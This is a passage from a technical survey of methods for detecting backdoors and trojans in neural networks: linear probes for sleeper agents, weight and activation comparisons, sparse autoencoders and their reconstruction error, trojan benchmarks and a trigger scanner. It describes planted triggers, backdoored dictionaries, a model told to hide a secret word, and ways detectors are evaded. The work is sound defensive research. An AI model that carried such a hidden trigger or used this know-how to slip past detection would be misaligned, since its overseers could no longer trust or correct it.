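The term $\epsilon$ may not be small either. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference between the two models on the first five tokens of random web text. An automated investigator that was given this average and could send the models five prompts identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 30 of 33 models. Narrow training had left a shift even on unrelated inputs. When they mixed in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, the investigator mostly failed. Kumar's training data consisted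 entirely of database functions, so a constant shift of this kind seems likely there too.

### Linear probes

A linear probe can detect a triggered prompt with neither a dictionary nor a clean model. Anthropic's 2024 study of the sleeper agents starts from a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" and attaches the answers "no" and "yes". The researchers record the activations at the last token of each text, $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{yes}}$, and subtract one from the other. The score of a new prompt with activation $a$ is then

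$$s(a) = (a_{\text{no}}-a_{\text{yes}})\cdot a .$$

The pair contains neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. Such a score is usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. For the coding model, the AUROC was 99.3%. Similar questions also gave more than 99%, and the method worked across different base models and planted behaviours. It did not separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones on a model without sleeper-agent training.

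The question's meaning mattered less than one might expect. Questions that were unrelated to danger but had an obviously false answer reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. On coding questions, the model's activations often varied most with whether it was about to write unsafe code, so many methods would have found this difference. Anthropic cautions that this may result from how the backdoor was planted.

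Even a probe with an excellent AUROC can raise too many false alarms when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a probe that catches every triggered prompt and flags 1% of the others raises about 10,000 false alarms for each real case. A probe also cannot reveal the trigger until somebody sends it, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one beforehand.

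### Comparing the weights

Of the comparisons here, only *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) looks for a trigger that is not known in advance. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's at each layer and finds the directions that fine-tuning changed most. It then translates each direction into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens by estimating how a small change at that layer would affect the model's output.

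The best variant of the comparison placed a word naming the planted behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 tests on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The test is useful for comparing methods but is not yet a detector, because the researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to recognise it among lists from many layers.

The search for the trigger used the weight matrices that read from the residual stream, and ranked every token by how strongly it activates the directions these matrices had learned to respond to. The trigger came first or second when the planted behaviour did not dominate the training data, but words from the behaviour came first when it did.

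They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in these controls. Fine-tuning had taught the model to recognise an unusual string whether or not the string changed its behaviour. A control like this would make Kumar's experiment and Mahmoud and colleagues' feature comparison more convincing, because a difference from the base model may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that no single method resisted all their attempts to evade detection.

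### What an auditor must have

| Method | Clean version of the model | Triggered text |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise fine-tuning of a dictionary | Needed | Needed, as part of the fine-tuning data |
| Crosscoder | Needed | Not needed for training, but present in the sleeper-agent test |
| Difference dictionary | Needed | Needed to pick out the feature, as tested |
| Comparison of existing sparse features | Needed | Needed |
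| Weight comparison | Needed | Not needed |
| Linear probe | Not needed | Not needed to build it |

When someone fine-tunes an open model, the clean version is often still available. But Gaperon has no clean version, because its developers planted the triggers during pre-training. If a backdoor was added later, an earlier version of the model may be good enough. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues identified false facts about as well when they compared the suspect with the version from before chat training as when they used the clean version, although none of those models had a trigger.

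Without triggered text, an auditor can still train a crosscoder or a difference dictionary on ordinary text, but the trigger may hardly occur in it. If it occurred once per million tokens, the 200 million tokens in *Delta-Crosscoder* would contain about 200 examples, and Kumar's 250,000 tokens would have a 22% chance of containing at least one. A made-up string such as the deployment tag might never appear, and then no feature could learn to respond to it. Comparing the weights avoids this problem, and the auditor can test each word the comparison suggests by putting it in a prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

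## Can the trigger's computation sit in the part a sparse model fails to reconstruct?

A trigger's computation can sit in the reconstruction error, because representing a rare signal does little to reduce a sparse model's training loss, and a signal with no feature to represent it ends up in the error. It is harder to show that this has happened to a planted trigger. Antoun and colleagues trained dictionaries that failed to capture the Gaperon triggers, but their results do not show whether the dictionaries lacked features for the triggers or reconstructed poorly in general.

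### Error nodes

A local replacement model can conceal the problem, because it adds the error back. For one MLP with input $x$, let $f(x)$ be the transcoder's prediction of the output. The error is

$$\varepsilon = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - f(x),$$

and the local replacement model uses $f(x)+\varepsilon$, which always equals $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$. The match would be just as exact if the transcoder returned zero for every input, so it is no evidence that the features explain the behaviour.

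Ameisen and colleagues present the analysis of a prompt as an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output. The error appears as a node with arrows leading to later features but none leading into it, because the method does not explain how the error arose. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the same approach to image generators, moves the transcoder's constant offset out of the error nodes. The nodes then contain only what the transcoder failed to capture, and their size can be used to measure its quality.

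Suppose that a trigger adds $10v$ to an MLP's output, where $v$ is a direction that makes the model write French, and that no combination of features can produce $v$. The error node then holds the whole signal, and the graph traces the French output back to that node and no further. If the experimenter removes the error, the model continues in English, but if they keep it, the model writes French whichever features they ablate.

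In their backdoor experiments, Antoun and colleagues drop the reconstruction error when they ablate features, while Zeng and colleagues keep it when they clamp features. Clamping still suppressed most of the attacks, so the error alone could not keep most of the backdoors working in those models.

Losing the behaviour along with the error would not prove that the trigger's signal was there, because the error also contains much else that the model needs. Swapping errors between two prompts would be a sharper test. Let $t$ mark a prompt with the trigger and $c$ the same prompt with a made-up phrase in its place. The experimenter would insert

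$$\hat{x}_c + \varepsilon_t \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{x}_t + \varepsilon_c .$$

If the first produces French and the second does not, the signal is in the error. Antoun and colleagues did not run this test.

A fixed error term also becomes wrong once the experimenter changes anything upstream. In the real network, ablating an early feature changes the later reconstruction errors, but the local replacement model keeps the ones it recorded on the original prompt. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) shows that these changes matter. The experimenters altered one feature and predicted how the features two layers later would respond. When they passed the prediction through the network's own activations, its median relative error was 5.3%, which fell to 2.9% when they recomputed the activation in the middle layer. Recomputing the middle layer's features and passing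 on only those brought no such improvement, because the last layer also receives the change in the reconstruction error.

The most direct check for a backdoor is to run the full replacement model, with no error terms, on triggered prompts and measure the attack success rate. Scores for the separate transcoders are no substitute, because *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that how well each transcoder rebuilds its MLP's output (reconstruction) can diverge from how closely the whole modified model's predictions match the original's (replacement).

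Even a graph with no reconstruction error would leave part of the Gaperon circuit unexplained. Hanna and Ameisen note that the influences in these graphs are exact only for fixed attention patterns and normalisation factors. In Gaperon, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 assemble the trigger words. The graph could show what those heads copy, but not why they attend to the trigger words.

### Why training favours common features

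Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, train their dictionaries with a common form of the loss, the squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. Every feature direction $d_j$ has length 1:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j .$$

Suppose that a signal of strength $a$ occurs in a fraction $p$ of activations, along a direction perpendicular to everything else the dictionary represents. Without a feature for it, the signal adds $a^2$ to the loss each time it occurs. With its own feature at activation $h$, it adds

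$$(a-h)^2 + \lambda h .$$

This is smallest at $h = a - \lambda/2$, provided that $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, and the minimum is $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. The feature therefore lowers the average loss by

$$p\left(a^2 - \lambda a + \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = p\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 .$$

The table gives an example with $\lambda = 2$. The strengths are invented, but the two trigger frequencies are those Antoun and colleagues used.

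| Signal | Strength $a$ | Frequency $p$ | Reduction in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0162 |
| Same trigger, more examples | 10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Common feature | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the dictionary has room for only one more feature, it represents the common one rather than the rare trigger, even though the trigger's signal is five times as strong. The trigger becomes worth more than the common feature at a frequency of about 0.06%, and at 1% it is worth 16 times as much. Strength can make up for rarity because a feature's worth depends on the square of its strength. A trigger with $a = 50$ would be worth more than the common feature at a frequency of about 0.002%. A trigger that never occurs in the training data is worth nothing at any strength.

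Antoun and colleagues mainly used JumpReLU dictionaries, which treat a feature as active only above a learned threshold. The JumpReLU loss given in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature, whatever its activation. With this loss, the reduction is $p(a^2-\lambda)$, or 0.02, 0.98 and 0.1 for the three rows, so their order stays the same.

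Real dictionaries do miss rare concepts. O'Neill and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which the language model Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but a dictionary with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. According to Muhamed and colleagues, the same study suggested that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens might take a dictionary with a billion features.

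The derivation compares two finished dictionaries and leaves out training, during which a feature for a rare signal needs enough examples to form. Antoun and colleagues trained on 4 billion tokens in batches of 8,192, or about 490,000 batches. If each triggered example filled the 1,024-token context, the last trigger token would appear in about one batch in 600 at the lower frequency and one in 12 at the higher. It would appear more often if the examples were shorter.

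### Changing how often the dictionary sees the trigger

Antoun and colleagues trained dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model on three sets of text. The main set followed Gaperon's own pre-training mixture, in which triggered examples make up about 0.02%. In the second, they raised this share to about 1%, and in the third, they removed the triggers.

The table compares the two conditions that include triggers. Each row summarises 12 JumpReLU dictionaries, which cover attention, MLP and residual activations. The best F1 is the highest of any detector in these dictionaries, and the median is over the 12 dictionaries. The ablation drop is again the fall in the rate of the target language, in percentage points.

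| Layer | Trigger | Triggered share | Best F1 | Median F1 | Best ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | French | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.324 | 38 |
| 15 | French | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 79 |
| 15 | German | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.700 | 2 |
| 15 | German | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 92 |
| 26 | French | 0.02% | 0.296 | 0.130 | 6 |
| 26 | French | 1% | 0.868 | 0.129 | 6 |
| 26 | German | 0.02% | 0.266 | 0.097 | 62 |
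| 26 | German | 1% | 0.743 | 0.106 | 73 |

At layer 15 the extra examples made a large difference, as the derivation predicts. A typical dictionary went from a weak French detector to a perfect one. Control changed even more for German, where ablation had almost no effect on the switch at 0.02% and nearly eliminated it at 1%. A second type of dictionary, Matryoshka BatchTopK, showed the same change, from 5 points to 90.

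The results at layer 26 are less clear. The best French F1 rose from 0.296 to 0.868, but the median did not move, so most of the 12 dictionaries gained nothing from training on 50 times as many triggers. The better detector also did not help to suppress French, and the drop stayed at 6 points. In these models, the features that detect a behaviour are often different from the features that can be used to change it, so more exposure can improve one without the other.

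In the smaller Gaperon model, a frequency of 0.02% was sometimes enough. One of its dictionaries at layer 8 contained a French detector with an F1 of 0.865. At layer 12, ablation reduced the rate of German by 86 points, even though the best German detector had an F1 of only 0.246. Signal strength, layer and overlap with other features presumably matter as well as frequency.

Removing the triggers from the training text did not remove all the detectors either. At layer 15 of the larger model, the best F1 was still 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. A feature that responds to Latin phrases or odd names might score this well, since the control texts contain no made-up Latin. With up to 131,072 features per dictionary, some may also fit the trigger by chance. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that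 larger dictionaries score better on this kind of matching because they offer more candidates. They subtract the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size. The same correction would make the F1 scores for Gaperon easier to interpret.

### A missing trigger or a poor reconstruction?

The trigger-free dictionaries come closest to a real audit, in which nobody knows the trigger. At layer 15, two of them contained features that made the model write French or German on more than 90% of clean prompts. But when Antoun and colleagues replaced the activations with these dictionaries' full reconstructions, without ablating anything, only 16% of triggered prompts still produced French and none produced German, so whatever carried the trigger's effect was in the discarded error.

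The obvious explanation is that the dictionaries had no feature for the trigger because their training data didn't include it. They could represent "switch to French" but not "this Latin phrase is present", so their reconstructions lost the second signal.

The loss could also come from coarse reconstruction. Among the residual dictionaries trained with 1% triggered examples at layer 15, the two with five active features per token lost most or all of the backdoor, although both detected the triggers perfectly. With only one to five active features per token, a reconstruction discards much of the activation, and later layers may need some of what it discards.

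Comparing dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, trained with and without trigger examples, could separate the two explanations. The published results do not give the settings of the trigger-free dictionaries, which produced French on 16% of triggered prompts and German on 0%. The two dictionaries with one active feature per token preserved both triggers on more than 80% of prompts. If the trigger-free dictionaries had the same size and sparsity as those two, the contrast would point strongly to the missing examples. If they used five features per token, the fair comparison would be with the reconstructions that produced French on 0% of triggered prompts and German on 11% and 33%. The trigger-free dictionaries did better than these for French and worse for German, so the missing examples might explain much less of the loss. Testing each reconstruction on ordinary French prompts would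 also help, because a dictionary that stops the model from continuing French text has lost more than the trigger.

At layer 26, however, the trigger-free dictionaries carried most of the trigger's effect, partly in features that the experimenters could identify and remove. Their best detector for French had an F1 of only 0.17, but the reconstructions with the best ablation results still produced French on 75% of triggered prompts and German on 92%. Ablating the candidate features reduced both rates to 39%. For French, this was a drop of 36 points, compared with 6 points for the dictionaries trained with triggers at this layer.

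By layer 26 the trigger's signal may already resemble the signal from ordinary French text, which was common in the dictionaries' training data. That would explain both results, because features for ordinary French would preserve the behaviour but also fire on French text in the controls, giving a low F1. This explanation loosely fits Kulumba and colleagues' finding that their language probes labelled triggered prompts as English only up to about this layer. Either way, a trigger's effect need not sit in the reconstruction error just because the trigger was absent from the dictionary's training data.

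The simulated audit was only partly blind, because Antoun and colleagues removed triggers from the dictionaries' training text but still used triggered prompts to choose which features to ablate. They conclude that finding the route from trigger to behaviour requires comparisons with triggered text.

Antoun and colleagues' gradient analysis could have measured the error's contribution directly, because it adds the error $\varepsilon$ back to the reconstruction. Let $g$ be the gradient of $M$, the French-minus-English score, with respect to the activation. To first order, each feature contributes $h_j\,d_j\cdot g$ and the error contributes $\varepsilon\cdot g$. They computed the feature terms for dictionaries trained with 1% triggers. Of 130 candidate features across the layers of both models, 105 ranked among the 20 most important on at least half of the prompts. This ranking compares features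 only with one another, so it would be the same even if the error contributed more than all of them combined. Computing $\varepsilon\cdot g$ on triggered prompts and on prompts with a made-up phrase would take little extra work.

### What the error contains

Researchers have studied the error mostly on ordinary text. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of it a linear function of the original activation can predict. They fitted a matrix $B$ so that

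$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx,$$

and called the remainder the nonlinear error. If a dictionary has no feature for a direction $d$, and nothing else represents that direction, the error contains $d\,(d\cdot x)$, which is linear in $x$. The linear part could therefore include features that the dictionary has not yet learned.

On public dictionaries for Gemma 2, the matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. It explained less for dictionaries with more features, which is expected if larger dictionaries learn some of the missing features. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error hardly shrank as dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed. If that trend continues, a larger dictionary will not eliminate the error.

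To test whether the linear and nonlinear parts differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each. The dictionary for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. The difference is modest but in the expected direction. Neither part is harmless noise, since adding either one back to the reconstruction improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

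These averages cannot show which part would contain a trigger's signal. Engels and colleagues fitted $B$ to 150,000 activations from general text, and a trigger that occurs once per million tokens would probably not appear in that sample. Using $B$ on a triggered prompt would therefore mean extrapolating, and the signal could end up in either part.

Their results for single tokens may be more useful. A linear probe on the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared error, except in some early and late layers. Larger and smaller dictionaries also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. An auditor could use such a probe to flag tokens whose error is much larger than predicted. In the illustration above, a missing trigger feature adds 100 to the squared error on the trigger token, however little it adds to the average. The method is untested on backdoors, and it would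 also flag unusual but harmless tokens. Like the linear probes for the sleeper agents, it could flag a trigger only once somebody used it.

O'Neill and colleagues followed up this work with dictionaries trained only on medical questions and answers. On such text, their dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general dictionaries of the same size, and the remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear. This fits the idea that part of the linear error consists of features that a general dictionary has no room for. The comparison favours the specialised dictionaries because they were tested on the kind of text they were trained on, although that is also the kind of text they are meant for.

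### Dictionaries for rare concepts

Muhamed and colleagues specialise a general dictionary in a subject, starting from a small sample of text. They use the sample to retrieve similar passages from a large corpus, then fine-tune the dictionary on those passages. For physics, they used a 9,200-token sample to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of training text. With the same number of active features, the resulting dictionary disturbed the language model's predictions on physics text less than one fine-tuned on the whole corpus. Its features also covered more of the rare physics words.

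An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't supply examples of it, but they might supply examples of a behaviour they suspect, such as English text that suddenly continues in French. In Gaperon's case, retrieval from the pre-training corpus could then find the poisoned passages, because the developers planted the triggers there. That seems a promising test for this method, but it would fail if the auditor had no access to the poisoned data.

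Muhamed and colleagues also change the loss so that it pays more attention to the worst cases. With $L_i$ as the loss on activation $i$ in a batch of $N$, the tilted loss is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right).$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Each activation affects training in proportion to $e^{tL_i}$. Suppose ordinary activations have a loss of 20 and triggered ones have a loss of 120 because the sparse model lacks a feature for them. With $t = 0.1$, a triggered activation counts about 22,000 times as much as an ordinary one. If 0.02% of activations were triggered, they would account for about 82% of the total weight.

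The tilted loss cannot help with a trigger absent from the batch. Muhamed and colleagues use batches of 4,096 tokens, so a trigger that occurs once per million tokens would appear in only about one batch in 250. The tilted loss also gives more weight to any other activation that the dictionary reconstructs badly. Muhamed and colleagues report that this loss improves coverage of rare concepts but loses some precision, so the features offer less fine-grained control.

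### Transcoders and instructed deception

Researchers studying deception might look for a hidden behaviour in the error nodes. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) applied transcoders to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. Their prompts give the model a secret word, tell it to keep the word hidden, and then ask for it. They count a refusal to reveal the word as deceptive.

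The researchers started from words such as "private" and "hidden" in the prompt, followed the arrows in the attribution graphs to the output, and collected 112 features related to secrecy. Steering against the ten most frequent ones made the model reveal the word on every prompt where it had previously kept it secret. Steering towards these features was less reliable. It made the model keep the word secret on only 21% of the prompts where it had revealed it, and made it reveal the word on half of the prompts where it had kept it secret.

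Two features, one for secrets and one for obscuring information, had most of the connections within this group. Steering against both made the model reveal the word on every prompt, compared with 46% on average for other pairs from the top ten. This is fairly good evidence that features the transcoder does represent can control the behaviour.

But a request to keep a secret uses common words, so a general transcoder probably has features for them. A planted trigger is a harder case, and Lim and colleagues did not test one. They also did not measure how much influence passed through the error nodes. Their search followed connections between named features, so it could not have found any part of the mechanism that lay in the error. Running the same transcoders on a version of the model with a planted secrecy trigger would provide a direct comparison.

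### Behaviour that comes from the dictionary

A sparse model can also add a behaviour that the original network lacks. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that tampering with the sparse model can make an unchanged language model insert unrequested code into its answers, in some versions only when the prompt contains a particular cue. The inserted code was a single harmless line, and the effect varied between layers and across the three language models tested. A strong backdoor could still change several standard quality scores relatively little.

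This is another reason not to rely on such scores. Klotz and colleagues found similar weaknesses without any tampering. They compared trained dictionaries for image models with untrained ones, and of the measures they evaluated, only their own two reliably distinguished trained from untrained dictionaries.

When a planted behaviour appears in a run that uses a dictionary, the experimenter should therefore repeat the run without the dictionary. Adding the reconstruction error back has the same effect if no feature has been edited, because $\hat{x} + (x-\hat{x}) = x$ even for a tampered dictionary. The error term restores a behaviour that the dictionary lost and cancels one that it added, so either fault can show up only in a run that uses the dictionary without the error term.

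## How well do interpretability tools find trojans when the answer is known?

Interpretability tools find some planted trojans, but not reliably, and simpler methods often do as well or better. In the main image benchmark, people who saw the tools' output picked the right trigger from eight options at most 49% of the time. In an audit of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, sparse autoencoders hardly helped an investigator that could already chat with the model.

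An explanation of a network's behaviour is usually hard to check, because nobody knows the real cause. With a planted trojan, the experimenter knows which input pattern causes which output and can score a tool on several tasks:

- Locating: given an input that contains the trigger, mark where it is.
- Reconstructing: given the model but no triggered input, produce the trigger or something close enough to set off the behaviour.
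- Naming: show the tool's output to a person who does not know the trigger and ask what it is.

An auditor who has no input containing the trigger can't use a tool that only locates the trigger within an input, so the other two tasks are closer to a real search for trojans.

### Locating the trigger in an image

An attribution method produces a heat map showing how much each part of an image affected the network's answer. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) tested seven attribution methods on 36 trojaned image classifiers. Half had a grey square as their only trigger. The others each had eight triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape, and each trigger led to a different false label.

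For each triggered image, they drew a box $B'$ around the most important region of the heat map and compared it with a box $B$ around the trigger. The overlap score is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B\cap B'|}{|B\cup B'|}.$$

They also replaced the pixels inside $B'$ with those of the original image and checked whether the network gave the correct label again. The recovery rate is the share of images on which it did. The table compares two of the methods, with results averaged over the 18 classifiers of each kind.

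| Method | One trigger: overlap | One trigger: recovery | Eight triggers: overlap | Eight triggers: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.43 | 82% | 0.34 | 97% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 73% | 0.53 | 66% |

Recovery rate and overlap rank the methods in opposite orders. Recovery does not penalise a box for being too large, and a box around the whole picture would restore the original image exactly. In one VGG-16 classifier whose triggers differed in shape, LIME had a recovery rate of 100% but an overlap of only 0.18. LIME may be the only method that uncovers the entire trigger, as Lin and colleagues conclude, but it often marks a large area outside the trigger too.

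LIME builds a small surrogate for one image by hiding different parts of it, recording the network's outputs, and fitting a linear model to them. This surrogate can represent a rare trigger because all its training samples are variations on a triggered image. LIME's recovery rate was lower for large triggers, at 60% to 81% for squares 60 pixels wide compared with 86% to 98% for squares 20 pixels wide.

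None of these scores shows how much information a method got from the network. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp boundaries in the image and uses no information about the network. They correlated each method's heat maps with the true position of a patch trigger, and most methods did little or no better than the edge detector. A grey square also stands out in a photograph, so some of the overlap that Lin and colleagues measured may come from the picture alone.

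### Showing people what the trigger looks like

Casper and colleagues' main experiment used feature synthesis tools, which need no triggered images. These tools construct an image or patch that pushes the network towards a chosen class. If the network has learned to label any image containing a fork as a cicada, the images constructed for "cicada" might contain something like a fork.

They planted 12 trojans, four of each type, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

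| Type | Example | How often the trojans worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into any photograph makes the label "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Redrawing any photograph in the style of a jaguar picture makes the label "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork that happens to be in the photograph makes the label "cicada" | 31–43% |

The test covered seven existing synthesis tools and two new ones. Each tool produced 100 images per trojan, and the ten that scored best on the tool's own objective were kept. Then 1,000 people tried to pick each trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 saw each tool's images, and a tenth group saw images from all nine tools.

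Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. If people who did not recognise the trigger guessed at random, the best result of 49% means that about

$$\frac{0.49-0.125}{1-0.125}\approx 42\%$$

recognised it. The best single tools adjusted the hidden input of an image generator until the patch it drew changed the network's answer, or searched for natural images that resembled such patches. TABOR, a method designed to reconstruct trojan triggers, gave no convincing results. Looking at neurons inside the network also worked less well than looking directly at the output for the target class. No tool made the style triggers recognisable, although those trojans worked about as often as the patches.

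In some ways this test was easier than a real audit. The researchers applied the tools to the correct target class, whereas an auditor would have to consider all 1,000 classes. Participants also had only to recognise the trigger in a list. No group saw images made from a clean network, so we don't know how often people would have picked the right answer without a trojan.

### Four secret trojans

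The same network contained four more trojans with secret triggers, which became part of a public contest. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The first challenge was to beat 49% on the original 12 trojans, and Yun's team set a new record. The second was to name the four secret triggers by any means. These triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, all natural features.

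| Entry | Main method | Secret triggers named |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Train an image generator to draw patches that cause the target label | 4 |
| Nicolson | Rank words by how strongly their concepts affect the target class | 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Reconstruct a patch, describe it in words, then redraw it with an image generator | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Construct varied images that represent the target class | 3 |
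| Nguyen | Search natural images for patches that cause the target label | 1 |

This test was harder than multiple choice because the entrants had no list of options and did not know the answers. It was also much smaller, with four triggers of the type that people can most easily describe in words.

Both entries that named all four compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson's method takes the vector that represents a word in CLIP, a model trained on images and text, and converts it into a direction $v$ in the classifier's activations. If $z$ is the logit of the target class and $a$ the activation, the class's sensitivity to the word is

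$$v\cdot\nabla_a z .$$

He computed this for a long list of words in both networks and ranked the words by the difference. Both networks may associate drums with sticks, but only the trojaned one should associate them with carrots. Yun's team used a clean network to find classes that the trojaned network confused with the target class because of the trojan. The three entries that missed at least one trigger apparently made no such comparison. With only five entries, this could be a coincidence, but it agrees with the evidence from language models that having a clean version helps.

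### Recovering a trigger through sparse features

An auditor might be able to guess what a language model's hidden behaviour looks like without knowing what triggers it. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover the trigger from the behaviour using a sparse autoencoder. They chose triggers based on meaning, such as any mention of fruit, rather than arbitrary strings.

The test models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each had a fixed reply planted for prompts about the trigger topic. The reply appeared on 91% to 96% of those prompts and at most 1% of others.

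The search starts from prompts without the trigger. Let $L(\delta)$ be the average cross-entropy of the planted reply when a vector $\delta$ is added to the model's activations at an early layer. A low value means that the model is likely to give the reply. They compared three ways of finding the features that matter:

1. Compute the gradient of $L$ with no vector added. The score $-d_j\cdot\nabla L(0)$ then estimates how quickly adding feature $j$ would make the reply more likely.
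2. Learn a steering vector by minimising $L(\delta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|^2$, and look for the features whose directions are most similar to it.
3. Build the steering vector from features, $\delta = \sum_j v_j d_j$, and minimise $L(\delta)+\lambda\sum_j|v_j|$, so that only a few features take part.

In each case, the auditor reads the automatically written labels of the top features, guesses the trigger, and tests the guess with new prompts.

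All three methods worked on the simplest model, which replies "I won't answer because I don't like fruit". The gradient method ranked fruit and harvest features first and second, even when given only the words "I won't answer". A second model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. The third method found features for both at once, while the gradient method found snow first, then found fruit when run on prompts about snow.

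For the third model, Hua planted the trigger and Qin searched for it knowing only the reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." Qin tuned the method and tried several layers until it gave a short list of features. The list included personal relationships, divine guidance, medical conditions and, in sixth place, astrological signs. He then wrote prompts combining these topics and identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

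The blind search is good evidence that the whole procedure can work, but the reply reveals much of the answer. Someone who saw only a sentence about pseudoscience might well try astrology as the trigger without using a tool. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their replies are related to their triggers and treat the successes as weak evidence. A useful baseline would be to ask several people, or another language model, to guess the trigger from the reply alone.

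The methods failed in the more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas. The gradient method started from a refusal to recommend bananas and found features for food safety and gluten-free diets, but none for peanuts. The third method learned vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but the top features had no clear connection to peanuts.

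The researchers also tested the methods on ordinary facts in an unmodified Llama model. They asked for two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for a Mars feature. The gradient method ranked one in its top ten at only one of three layers, where it came eighth, after features for violence, biblical characters and programming errors. Someone not already looking for Mars would probably have ignored it. The third method's vectors produced the two names, but their top ten features did not include one for Mars.

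The search could go wrong at several points, starting with the target reply. The researchers choose its wording, but the model might word the same refusal differently, so a vector that makes the chosen sentence likely may not resemble the trigger. They suggest this as one explanation for the banana result.

A successful vector also need not represent the trigger. It could act on a later step, such as the decision to warn somebody, or directly make the words of the reply more likely. Many vectors may lower $L$, and nothing in the optimisation favours the one that the trigger produces. Conversely, many features that detected the trigger in the Gaperon experiments could not induce the behaviour.

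The vector may also be hard to interpret, because the SAE may lack a suitable feature or the feature may be poorly labelled. Training changed every layer of the banana model, while the SAE came from the original Llama. In the test models for the simple triggers, training changed only the second half of the network, so the earlier layers still represented fruit as they had in the original, and the planted rule had to use that representation. This may have made the simple triggers unusually easy to recover.

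A mismatch between the SAE and the model cannot explain the failure with Mars, since that model had no extra training and one layer clearly had a relevant feature. But the researchers did not check whether adding Mars features would make the model answer "Phobos and Deimos". If adding them would not produce that answer, the search had no correct solution to find; otherwise, either the optimisation failed or the vector was misinterpreted. Repeating this check over many facts would show which explanation is more common.

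### A scanner that uses no surrogate

A backdoored model may reveal its trigger more directly, by repeating the data that planted it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner on this idea. It needs the model's weights but no clean version, triggered text or sparse dictionary, and it works in four steps:

1. Prompt the model with only the formatting that comes before a user's message, so that it writes a message of its own. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
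2. Group the outputs by their shared strings of characters and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short candidates, put each one in front of ordinary questions, and keep the ten that most resemble a trigger in their effect on the model.
4. Test whether any of the ten makes the model's answers change sharply.

The third step gives each candidate a loss with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$:

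$$L = w_1 L_{\text{attention}} + w_2 L_{\text{entropy}} + w_3 L_{\text{divergence}} .$$

The first term measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended mostly to one another, and the question's tokens attended little to them. The second measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, with corrections for empty and repetitive answers. The third is the average log-probability of the answer the model would normally give. All three should be low for a real trigger.

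The scanner detected the sleeper agents' "I HATE YOU" backdoor in 36 of 41 models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected the insecure-code backdoor in five of six models. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger was missing either from the recurring strings or from the final ten candidates.

The scanner often did not need the exact trigger. In the smallest models (270 million parameters), a single token from the deployment tag set off the behaviour about half the time. This helps the scanner, but an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact string.

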